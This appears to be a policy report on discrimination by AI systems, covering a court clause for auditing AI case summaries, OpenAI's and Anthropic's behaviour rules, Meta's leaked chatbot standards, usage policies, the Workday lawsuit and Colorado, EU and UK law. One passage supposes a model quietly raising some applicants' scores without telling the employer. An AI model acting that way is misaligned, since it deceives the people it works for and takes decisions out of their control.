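> **AI summaries of case files.** This clause applies when court staff use generative AI to summarise all or part of a case file for a judge who will decide any question in that case. The research attorney must not give the judge a summary that comments on a person's race, disability or other protected characteristic, unless it is relevant to a question before the judge and the summary cites the page of the file where it appears. Before giving the judge any summary, the attorney must compare it with the file and add any party's claim, defence, request or key piece of evidence that it omits. The attorney must save the AI's draft and the corrected version, and log the number of omissions for each party and whether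 that party had a lawyer or an interpreter. Every three months, the court's AI officer must compare the logged omissions for parties with and without a lawyer, and with and without an interpreter, then investigate any difference of more than five percentage points and record the cause. Every six months, and before any change of model or standing prompt, the officer must run 800 pairs of closed case files through the tool. The files in each pair must be identical except for names and pronouns. The officer must check each summary for missing claims, defences, requests and key pieces of evidence, and count the summaries that omit any of these items. If the omission rates for the two groups in this test differ by more than two percentage points, the officer must suspend the tool for this task that day and repeat the test on new files. If the second test also fails, the tool stays suspended, and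 research attorneys must recheck its summaries in every undecided case.

Paragraphs 2 and 3 cover faults that one person can see in one file. Paragraph 3 also replaces the duty to remove content with a duty to add what is missing, and gives the attorney a short checklist.

The other checks are for finding patterns. The half-yearly test is a paired-profile audit, so it can detect disparate treatment. The officer would have to leave out files in which a person's sex or race is part of the dispute, as Rickman did with care records. The quarterly check could reveal a disparate impact. For example, a tool might summarise a lawyer's typed brief well but miss half the points in a letter that someone wrote without legal help. Courts already know who had a lawyer or an interpreter, and the need for an interpreter is closely linked to national origin, so the officer could check for such a gap without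 asking anyone about their ethnicity.

The figures in paragraphs 6 and 7 depend on each other. Suppose that in 9% of pairs, one summary omits an item and the other does not. An unbiased tool would then exceed the two-point limit by chance in about 5% of tests, which is why the clause includes a second test. A tool with a true gap of three points would exceed the limit about 80% of the time. With only 100 pairs, an unbiased tool would exceed it about 40% of the time, and the officer would often suspend it for no reason.

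### The redraft and the task force's objections

The clause avoids most of the over-inclusion that worried the task force because it applies only to a particular task and reader. It does not cover legal research tools that summarise published judgments, since those judgments are not part of the case file, or a grammar checker that corrects an attorney's own summary. An attorney can still put biased language in a prompt, and the judge can still see a racist remark from the evidence if it is relevant and the summary cites the page.

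The clause is easier to criticize for covering too little. An attorney might read an AI summary, set it aside and write a memo from memory. The judge would never receive the AI's text, but the memo could have the same omissions. Extending the clause to any summary that an attorney reads would fix this, but it would also cover the automatic overviews that many document readers now offer. A court would probably do better to accept the gap at first and rely on the general duty to take reasonable steps. The general ban also remains useful for tasks that nobody has thought to write a clause for.

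Obsolescence is a smaller problem than the task force's argument implies, because the clause names no product or model and requires a new test for each new model. Its text does not need amending when the technology changes. The numbers may need to change, but the court could keep them in an appendix that the AI officer updates. A change in how courts work would be more serious. Learned Hand's software already helps draft rulings, and a system that drafts a ruling directly from the case file might never produce a summary for anyone to check. The annual review that Delfino proposed would give a court a regular chance to notice such a change.

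The task force asked courts what its proposal would cost them, but the question did not cover testing, because the rule does not require it. Each half-yearly test produces 1,600 summaries. If each takes five minutes to check, the test takes more than 130 hours, which a small rural court could not spare. Courts that use the same product and the same standing prompt could share one test. The routine check on every summary also takes time, and if it takes as long as reading the file without AI, the tool is not worth using for this task.

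The clause binds staff but not a judge who asks the tool for a summary directly. Standard 10.80 would apply to that judge, and at most it could add that judges "should" make the same comparison with the file. The half-yearly test would still help, because the AI officer can run it no matter who uses the tool and can tell the judges when the tool fails.

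## What do AI developers tell their models about discrimination?

California's rule binds court staff, but it cannot change how a model responds to them. The model's developer can do that by training the model to follow a document that describes how it should behave. The developer also has a usage policy, which restricts what customers may do with the model. If an employer instructs a model to mark down older applicants, the model should disregard the instruction under the first document. If the employer instead asks for neutral scores and then rejects every applicant over 50, the model never receives a discriminatory instruction, so only the usage policy applies.

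### Who can override a rule

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. Confusingly, the Spec uses "developer" for a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models. The table uses "the business" instead, which in these examples would be an employer or its software vendor.

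| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec | Uphold fairness; avoid hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI | Avoid erotica and gore outside suitable contexts |
| Developer | OpenAI or the business | Give information, not definitive legal or medical advice |
| User | The business or the user, explicitly | Avoid gratuitous abuse |
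| Guideline | The business or the user, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

The rule on fairness is at root level, so a vendor cannot override it by adding "prefer candidates under 35" to its standing instructions. That instruction would be enough if the rule were at developer level. At guideline level, an implied preference might be enough, such as one inferred from a careers page about a "young, energetic team."

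These levels describe how OpenAI wants conflicts to turn out. The software does not guarantee that outcome, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A buyer still has to test whether the model ignores the instruction about age.

### OpenAI's rule on fairness

When the model helps someone make a decision, it shouldn't discriminate or show a preference because of demographic details or protected traits "unless legally or contextually required". It should also apply the same reasoning and standards to similar situations.

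OpenAI illustrates the rule with a proof of Pythagoras's theorem. A user asks the model to score Mike's proof from 1 to 5, and the model gives it a 5. The user then submits the same proof under the name Maria. The rule requires another 5, so a 4.5 would breach it. The example is a paired-profile audit with one pair, and it makes the provision a rule about behaviour, which outsiders can test by submitting matched cases and comparing the results. The rule also forbids preferences in either direction, so the small advantages that many newer models gave Black and female applicants would breach it too.

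The example is easier than most real cases. Both proofs appear in one conversation, so the model can see the score it gave Mike, but a screening tool may read each CV in a separate session. Scores may also differ between sessions by chance. The rule doesn't specify how many pairs to test or how large a gap to tolerate, so a tester has to choose both.

OpenAI's instruction to apply the same standard to everyone also does little about disparate impact, since a tool that marks down every career gap complies with it. It is also unclear whether the instruction covers summaries, because a model drafting a care note may not be helping anyone "make decisions". OpenAI's broader instruction to consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details should still apply.

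The exception for differences that the context requires is useful in medicine, where it would let a chatbot use the lower BMI threshold for a South Asian patient. It is riskier in hiring. OpenAI's only example is an age restriction on a service, which gives the model little guidance on how to respond to an employer who insists that customers expect young staff.

OpenAI also does not want its models to make the opposite error of refusing to discuss group differences at all. If a user asks for SAT scores by ethnicity, a refusal breaks the rule. The recommended answer gives the 2024 averages on this American university entrance test, including 1228 for Asian students and 1083 for White students, and mentions the influence of socioeconomic status and access to good schooling. A model may therefore report a difference between groups but should not use it to rate an individual lower.

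### Hateful content and two flatmate adverts

Another root-level rule bans hateful content about protected groups, including "any language that demeans or dehumanizes". The model may still reproduce such language for critical or educational purposes, for example to explain why a piece of propaganda is harmful.

Two of OpenAI's examples concern someone advertising for a flatmate in Brooklyn. If the user asks for "no white people", the model should write the advert without the exclusion, but if the user asks for "no parents", it should write the advert as requested rather than refuse. The second answer is defensible when a person is choosing whom to live with. But American housing law also protects families with children, and a landlord who advertised a whole flat with those words would probably break it. A model that learned from the example that "no parents" is harmless might write the landlord's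 advert. Following OpenAI's more general aim of stopping models from helping to break the law would lead it not to include those words.

The Spec also allows the model to translate, summarise or correct hateful text that the user supplies, as long as the model adds nothing hateful. A research attorney can therefore get a summary of racist evidence, which the California task force worried that restrictions on prompts might prevent. But if a social worker's notes demean a resident, an accurate summary may repeat the insult in the official record, and the social worker is then responsible for removing it.

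OpenAI's "red lines" rank above all these rules and include a general commitment not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The phrase might well apply to a screening tool that unfairly rejected 10,000 disabled applicants, but OpenAI does not define it, so an auditor could not say at what point the tool's rejections became a violation.

### What changed in October 2026

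The first Model Spec, from 2024, listed "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate" among the behaviours OpenAI wanted. By October 2025, the Spec had separate root-level rules for fairness and hate.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None is called fairness, and the closest is probably care, which includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms.

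The headings in OpenAI's Model Spec changed more than the structure beneath the values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

| Part of the Spec | October 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Red lines, including the one on exclusion | Unchanged |
| Levels of authority | Essentially unchanged |
| Stated purpose of root rules | More emphasis on privacy and on obeying the law, less on physical harm |
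| Duty to control side effects | Moved from root to user level |
| "Love humanity" and "be curious" | No longer separate sections |
| Detailed style guidance | Mostly retired |
| Use of context and past conversations | Much longer guidance |

The greater emphasis on obeying the law gives a model more reason to refuse illegal discrimination. The guidance on context, which tells the model to work out what people want from conversations, memories and other evidence, could help or harm. In hiring experiments, such background material widened the gaps between groups. A model might infer from a company's website that the company prefers a certain kind of recruit. One relevant safeguard, according to Newsroom America, is that the model should not adopt a perspective merely because it thinks the user wants to hear it.

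The move of the side-effects rule matters to anyone who relies on the Spec, because a business or user can explicitly override a user-level rule. A provision can therefore become much less binding without any change in its wording. A vendor that cites OpenAI's fairness rule to a council should state which version it means, and check the rule's wording and level after every update.

Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the model without guidance on difficult cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness, since hardly anyone would defend the 4.5. A harder example would teach more, such as one in which an employer has asked the model to reward continuous experience and one of two equally qualified applicants spent a year on maternity leave.

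### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks OpenAI's October update widened the difference.

Claude's constitution lets a business customise and restrict what Claude does, but not use Claude to work against users. Whatever the business instructs, Claude should not facilitate clearly illegal actions against users, such as illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. If a letting agency tells its Claude-based chatbot to say that every flat is taken when an enquirer has a foreign-sounding name, Claude should refuse.

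This protection is for users, so it does not clearly cover the most common hiring case, in which an employer uploads the CV of an applicant who has never interacted with Claude. Claude would have to rely on the constitution's broader values, which include fair treatment and avoiding harm to third parties. OpenAI's rule fits this case better because it applies whenever the model helps with a decision, whoever the decision is about.

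Claude may also lack the facts to tell whether discrimination is "illegal". British law, for example, sometimes allows an employer to treat people differently by age if the employer can justify it, and Claude cannot tell from a one-line instruction whether the employer has a justification. Much depends on Claude's judgement, because discrimination is not among the constitution's absolute prohibitions, which cover such things as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties.

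### Meta's exception for demeaning statements

Detailed rules can also allow discriminatory statements that a general rule would prohibit. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The document prohibited hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Under that exception, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than White people.

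Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about passages that allowed romantic conversations with children, the company removed them and said they had been mistakes. According to Reuters, Meta had not revised other passages that the journalists raised. Later that month, Meta announced further changes, which concerned teenagers' conversations with its chatbots, not race.

The specific rule was clearly worse than the general one here. A reviewer who knew only that hate speech was forbidden would probably have rejected the paragraph, but one who also knew the exception would have had to accept it. The error could also spread further than one reviewer's bad decision, because everyone who applied the standards would repeat it.

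But OpenAI's ban on demeaning language is just as specific and leads to the opposite result, so specificity alone does not explain Meta's failure. Under the Spec, a model could give a user test scores by ethnicity, with context, but could not write the paragraph that Meta allowed. Meta's precise wording also helped expose the problem, because journalists could point to the exception itself. If Meta had written only "treat every group with respect" and trained its chatbots in the same way, outsiders would have had to discover the behaviour by testing.

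A company can limit the damage by deciding in advance what its model should do when an exception defeats the purpose of a rule. OpenAI tells its models to disregard an instruction that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, and to default to inaction if two root-level principles conflict. If Meta's standards had worked that way, its model would have refused when the ban and its exception conflicted.

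### Rules or judgement

OpenAI argues that broad goals cannot settle cases where they conflict, such as a request for help harming someone. A model could in theory work out the answer from higher principles, but OpenAI considers this impractical mid-conversation and thinks it makes the model less predictable. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI (2026) also gives a democratic reason for publishing a framework, which is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

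Anthropic's constitution says that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate than judgement. Its main objection is that rules don't cover every situation, and following them rigidly in situations they don't cover can defeat their purpose. It also says that training on a narrow rule may have wider effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to put protecting itself above meeting people's needs. Similarly, a model trained to avoid racial judgements in hiring might also avoid discussing race when a doctor needs to know about it.

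OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. It says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases nobody anticipated. It also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's control.

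Both errors could occur if an employer asked a model to rank job applicants by years of unbroken employment. A literal model would do so without comment, and women would tend to rank lower. A paternalistic model might raise the women's scores without telling the employer, which would be disparate treatment. The new Spec favours pointing out the likely effect and leaving the decision to the employer. This is an advantage of relying on judgement, because OpenAI's fairness rule does little to prevent disparate impact.

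Judgement can miss discrimination, though, because a model that judges one applicant at a time, like a human reviewer, doesn't see how it would treat a similar applicant. Only a comparison revealed Claude Sonnet 4's inconsistent decisions on Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. A rule that identical cases must receive identical scores lets a tester check for such inconsistencies. It therefore makes sense to use a fixed rule for cases that differ only in an irrelevant trait, and judgement to decide whether a trait is relevant.

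### How developers measure bias

Neither approach helps if training fails to produce the intended behaviour. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI said its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Spec either. Some outside tests are encouraging, such as GPT-5.4-mini's results in Gao and colleagues' audit, but nothing in the audit connects those results to the Spec.

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi by phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The other version adds a sentence that gives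 the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype.

For ambiguous questions, BBQ combines how often the model is wrong with how often its wrong answers follow the stereotype:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ambiguous questions. It correctly answers "can't tell" to 980, follows the stereotype in 15 and goes against it in 5. Its accuracy is 98%, and the bracketed term is 2 × 15/20 − 1 = 0.5. The bias score is therefore (1 − 0.98) × 0.5 = 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype.

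A score of 0.01 is excellent for these questions, but three-quarters of the model's errors followed the stereotype. A tool that must rank 200 applicants also does not have the option of answering "can't tell", and the score does not measure what a care summary leaves out. An institution should treat a good BBQ result as a reason to consider a model, and then run its own audit on the intended task.

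### What customers may do with the models

Usage policies apply to the customer's conduct as well as the model's answers. The two companies' current policies differ most in how directly they address discrimination and how extensively they cover human review.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit ban on discrimination | No | Yes, for "protected attributes" |
| High-stakes uses | Human review before automated actions | Review by a qualified person before anyone relies on the advice or acts on it |
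| Reviewer's powers | Not stated | Must be able to change the recommendation |
| Telling the person affected | Not required by the clause on high-stakes uses | Required |
| Testing for group differences | Not required | Not among the requirements for high-risk uses |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including employment, housing, credit, insurance, education and medicine. *Usage policies* (2025) referred to high-stakes "decisions", while the new wording also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or access to essential services. An employer could therefore no longer argue that the rule doesn't apply to software that only filters applications before the real decision.

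The policy does not specify what the reviewer must look for. An employer could meet the requirement and still pass on nearly all of the bias if its staff followed biased recommendations as readily as Wilson and colleagues' participants did. The council social workers who edit the drafts that an OpenAI model writes for Magic Notes would probably meet it too, whether or not they noticed what a draft left out.

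Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids discriminatory practices based on attributes including race, religion, gender, caste and disability. The list omits age but is not exhaustive. When AI makes a high-risk recommendation, someone with relevant training or experience must review it "meaningfully" and remain responsible for the result. The person affected must be told clearly that AI produced the recommendation. In credit, these requirements cover approvals, refusals, loan limits and credit scores. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, also lists housing and employment among the high-risk areas and dates the policy to 12 November 2026.

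An older Anthropic policy restricted automated decisions about a person's employability or eligibility for housing. A 2025 update allowed high-risk uses with safeguards, but required the safeguards only when consumers would see the model's output, so an employer that ranked CVs internally could have argued that they did not apply. The current requirements cover anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, which closes most of that gap.

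Anthropic goes further for criminal courts and bans the use of its models to make or suggest decisions about matters such as charges, sentences and early release. Courts may still use the models for legal research. The ban prevents biased sentencing suggestions without requiring anyone to measure bias, and a court can check compliance by looking at what its staff asked the model to do.

Some policy clauses could make bias harder to find. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to infer sensitive attributes, which might stop an employer from guessing applicants' sex from their names, even to monitor for bias. It also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" without defining the term. Elsewhere the policy permits research, evaluation and benchmarking, so a council can probably audit its own note-taking tool, but an outside researcher may want written permission first.

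Enforcement mostly depends on what the companies can see. Both monitor use of their services and can cut off customers who break the rules. They may notice an instruction to reject disabled applicants, but they do not normally know whom an employer hires. Anthropic also invites users to report biased outputs by email or with a button in the product, but in recruitment the user is the employer, and the rejected applicant has probably never seen the output.

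## What does the law require, and do legal rules change practice?

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer who breaks their usage policies, but that does not help an applicant the customer has already rejected. Discrimination law can compensate that applicant. Most discrimination law predates AI and forbids an outcome without specifying how to avoid it. Newer laws written for automated decisions tend to require particular acts instead, such as sending a notice, keeping records or publishing an audit.

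### Can a software vendor be liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the HR software company Workday in February 2023. According to his complaint, he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017, and every employer had rejected him. His résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so software could have inferred his race and age. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Workday denies that its tools discriminate, and no court has found that they do.

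Workday argued that the federal laws against job discrimination did not apply to it, because it supplies software and does not employ the applicants. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and other courts had treated a third party as an agent when an employer handed it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring. The plaintiff, Mobley, plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed it the task of rejecting or advancing applicants. Lin found nothing in the laws that distinguishes giving this task to software from giving it to a person.

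At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using it do not know this, so they do not intend to discriminate, and if the vendor is not liable either, nobody is. Treating the vendor as an agent allows it to be held liable, but does not make every software company liable. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision.

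A general-purpose chatbot falls somewhere between these examples. An employer that asks it to sort 200 CVs by date is using it like a spreadsheet, but an employer that asks it which applicants to reject has delegated much the same job as Workday's customers allegedly did. Whether the model's developer would then be the employer's agent is an open question.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. A judge accepts plausible allegations as true at that stage, so Lin decided only that Mobley could try to prove those claims.

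Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, who could choose to join. Workday then argued that the federal age law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, and Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends.

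On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed further claims to proceed. California's employment law can protect applicants in other states because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, can argue that the software penalises signs of illness such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) lists employment gaps as another such sign, so marking applicants down for them may lead to a disability claim as well as a sex discrimination claim. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it had merit.

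### What the plaintiffs still have to prove

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's reply of 10 November, in which the company also asks Lin to break up the age group that more than 15,000 people have joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that customers choose which AI features to switch on and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

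That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most job applications fail everywhere. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. At that rate, nearly all of a group's applications would be rejected whether or not a tool halved the group's chances.

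The same figures make Mobley's own record weaker evidence of discrimination. If every application had an independent 7.6% chance of success, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time, and the share would be much higher among weaker applicants. Some of Workday's many applicants must have been rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination. To show a disparate impact, the plaintiffs need selection rates for whole groups.

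In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give plaintiffs its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday also did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The judge did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

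The privilege ruling could affect how other companies test. Workday tells the public that it tests its products rigorously, but applicants cannot see the results. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct such tests so that the results can stay privileged. This protection has some merit, since a company that feared disclosure might not test at all. But it also allows a company to learn that its tool disadvantages older applicants, leave the tool unchanged, and keep the evidence from the people it rejected.

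### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Lawsuits come after the harm, but an act Colorado passed in 2024 would have made companies look for discrimination beforehand. It covered "high-risk" AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, healthcare and other important services. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact that result from using AI.

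The act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with reservations about what he called a "complex compliance regime", and business groups lobbied against it. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI claimed violations of free speech and equal protection, and that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The clearest basis for the equal protection claim was the act's definition of discrimination, which exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

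Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement of the state's AI act, and a federal court ordered the delay on 27 April. The act was due to take effect on 30 June (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May, Governor Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189 (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*), which applies from 1 January 2027.

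| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing law |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Deployers needed both | No longer required |
| Discrimination that a company discovers | Report it to the attorney general | No duty to report |
| Role the technology must play | A substantial factor | More than a minimal factor, affecting the outcome |
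| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review | A way to challenge the decision | On request, where "commercially reasonable" |

Colorado's new act defines human review more precisely than most policies do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the software. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output. Companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, and an inspector could check most of these requirements from the records.

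But the review happens only when someone asks for it and covers only that person, so nobody has to compare rejection rates between groups. The act also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A note-taking product such as Magic Notes would probably fall outside it, even if its summaries omitted more of women's care needs than men's.

#### Arguments over the repeal

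Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both acts. He told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been a little ahead of his time. He considers AI a useful tool and had brought in more interested parties to find a balance. Senate President James Coleman said he once applied for a job and heard nothing, then got the same job two weeks later as "James, not Rashad". His experience amounts to a single paired test, but the act he supported doesn't require companies to run such tests.

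EPIC, a privacy and civil rights group, objects that the repeal removed the safety and testing requirements and left people with limited rights. It also criticises the number of industries exempt from the new act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a provision that expires in 2030 normally gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before facing action.

*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Goodwin, takes a more favourable view. It points out that the new act removed exemptions for banks and narrowed those for healthcare, and that "non-de minimis" is probably a lower threshold than "substantial factor". A company could therefore have fewer duties, but they could apply to more of its systems.

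Companies also remain liable under older discrimination laws. In a discrimination suit, a Colorado court must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. Goodwin expects this to push companies to do the testing that the legislature stopped requiring. That is plausible for a large vendor with many customers, but a small employer may not expect to be sued. A company that does test may also keep the results privileged, as Workday did.

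Dividing the fault can also cost the claimant money. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% responsible, the claimant can collect only $40,000 from the employer. If the vendor has gone bankrupt, the rest may be lost.

The lawsuit may also continue after the repeal of the law it challenged. The April order bars enforcement of both that law and replacement legislation until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that xAI intended to file a new request, although the repeal removed many of the provisions xAI had challenged.

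### California, the European Union and Britain

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, issued regulations that apply existing employment law to automated decisions. The regulations took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid an employer to use an automated system that discriminates on a protected ground, whether through disparate treatment or disparate impact. Their definition of an employer's agent can include a vendor that screens applicants.

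California does not require employers to test their systems for bias, but if someone sues, a court may consider whether the employer did so, how good and how recent the test was, what it found and how the employer responded. This gives employers a reason to test seriously, and to disclose the test if they want credit for it. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years, which gives claimants a better chance of finding selection rates. An employer that buys a screening tool should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to those data.

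The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone complains. It treats AI used for hiring, education, credit and access to public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. The provider, usually the developer or vendor, must manage risks, document the system and examine its training and test data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination. The Act removes one obstacle to this testing by letting the provider use sensitive personal data for it under strict conditions.

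The institution using the system has a separate list of duties:

1. Follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works.
2. Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
3. Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
4. Keep the system's logs for at least six months, where it controls them.
5. Tell workers before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

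Public bodies and some private ones, such as lenders, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they face. An ordinary private employer does not have to do this assessment for a CV-screening tool.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Goodwin notes that the EU institutions agreed in May to delay the Act. The negotiated timetable sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Europe's ordinary ban on discrimination applies in the meantime.

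Britain has no equivalent act, but its public sector equality duty already applies to AI. Section 149 of the Equality Act requires a public authority to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers councils, hospitals and state schools, as well as private companies when they carry out public functions. It controls only how an authority reaches a decision, so a council may adopt an imperfect tool if it has properly considered the effects on each group.

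The courts have interpreted "due regard" quite strictly for software that may be biased. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police broke the law by using facial recognition in public places without satisfying itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons, which the court found understandable, but the police still had to meet their own duty.

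A council that buys a note-taking tool is in much the same position if the vendor supplies only an average accuracy figure. A paired-profile audit would help the council meet its duty. But the duty doesn't specify a test method or how large a gap is acceptable, so a weak test might still satisfy it until someone brought a case.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government has reversed its position on much of this law. JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) reports that the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate impact claims. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, the stated reason was that fear of liability pushed employers into racial balancing. In September 2025, the EEOC told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact.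 In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

The Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion and the EEOC's vote to rescind the selection guidelines continued the retreat from disparate impact, but none of this repeals the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue, as the Workday plaintiffs are doing. They now have to pay for the investigation an agency might once have done, though, and statistics on thousands of applicants are expensive to obtain and analyse.

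Some states have strengthened their own laws. New York explicitly added disparate impact to its human rights law in December 2025. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact the same month, including some on automated hiring tools. Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI that results in illegal discrimination. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Whether an applicant can rely on a state agency now depends heavily on where the job is.

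The federal government does regulate "biased" AI, but it uses the word to mean ideological bias rather than discrimination. In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models must be truthful when people ask for facts or analysis, and must be ideologically neutral, so developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into their answers. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts outputs.

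A December 2025 memo from the White House's budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules. Agencies must write the principles into contracts and ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. They must also ask for a way users can report outputs that break the principles. A vendor that fails to comply can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The memo does not require anyone to compare how the model treats different groups.

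The same system can therefore be biased under one approach and acceptable under the other:

| Example | State law that covers disparate impact | Federal purchasing principles |
|---|---|---|
| A CV tool marks down career gaps, so fewer women pass | Unlawful unless the employer can justify it | Probably no breach |
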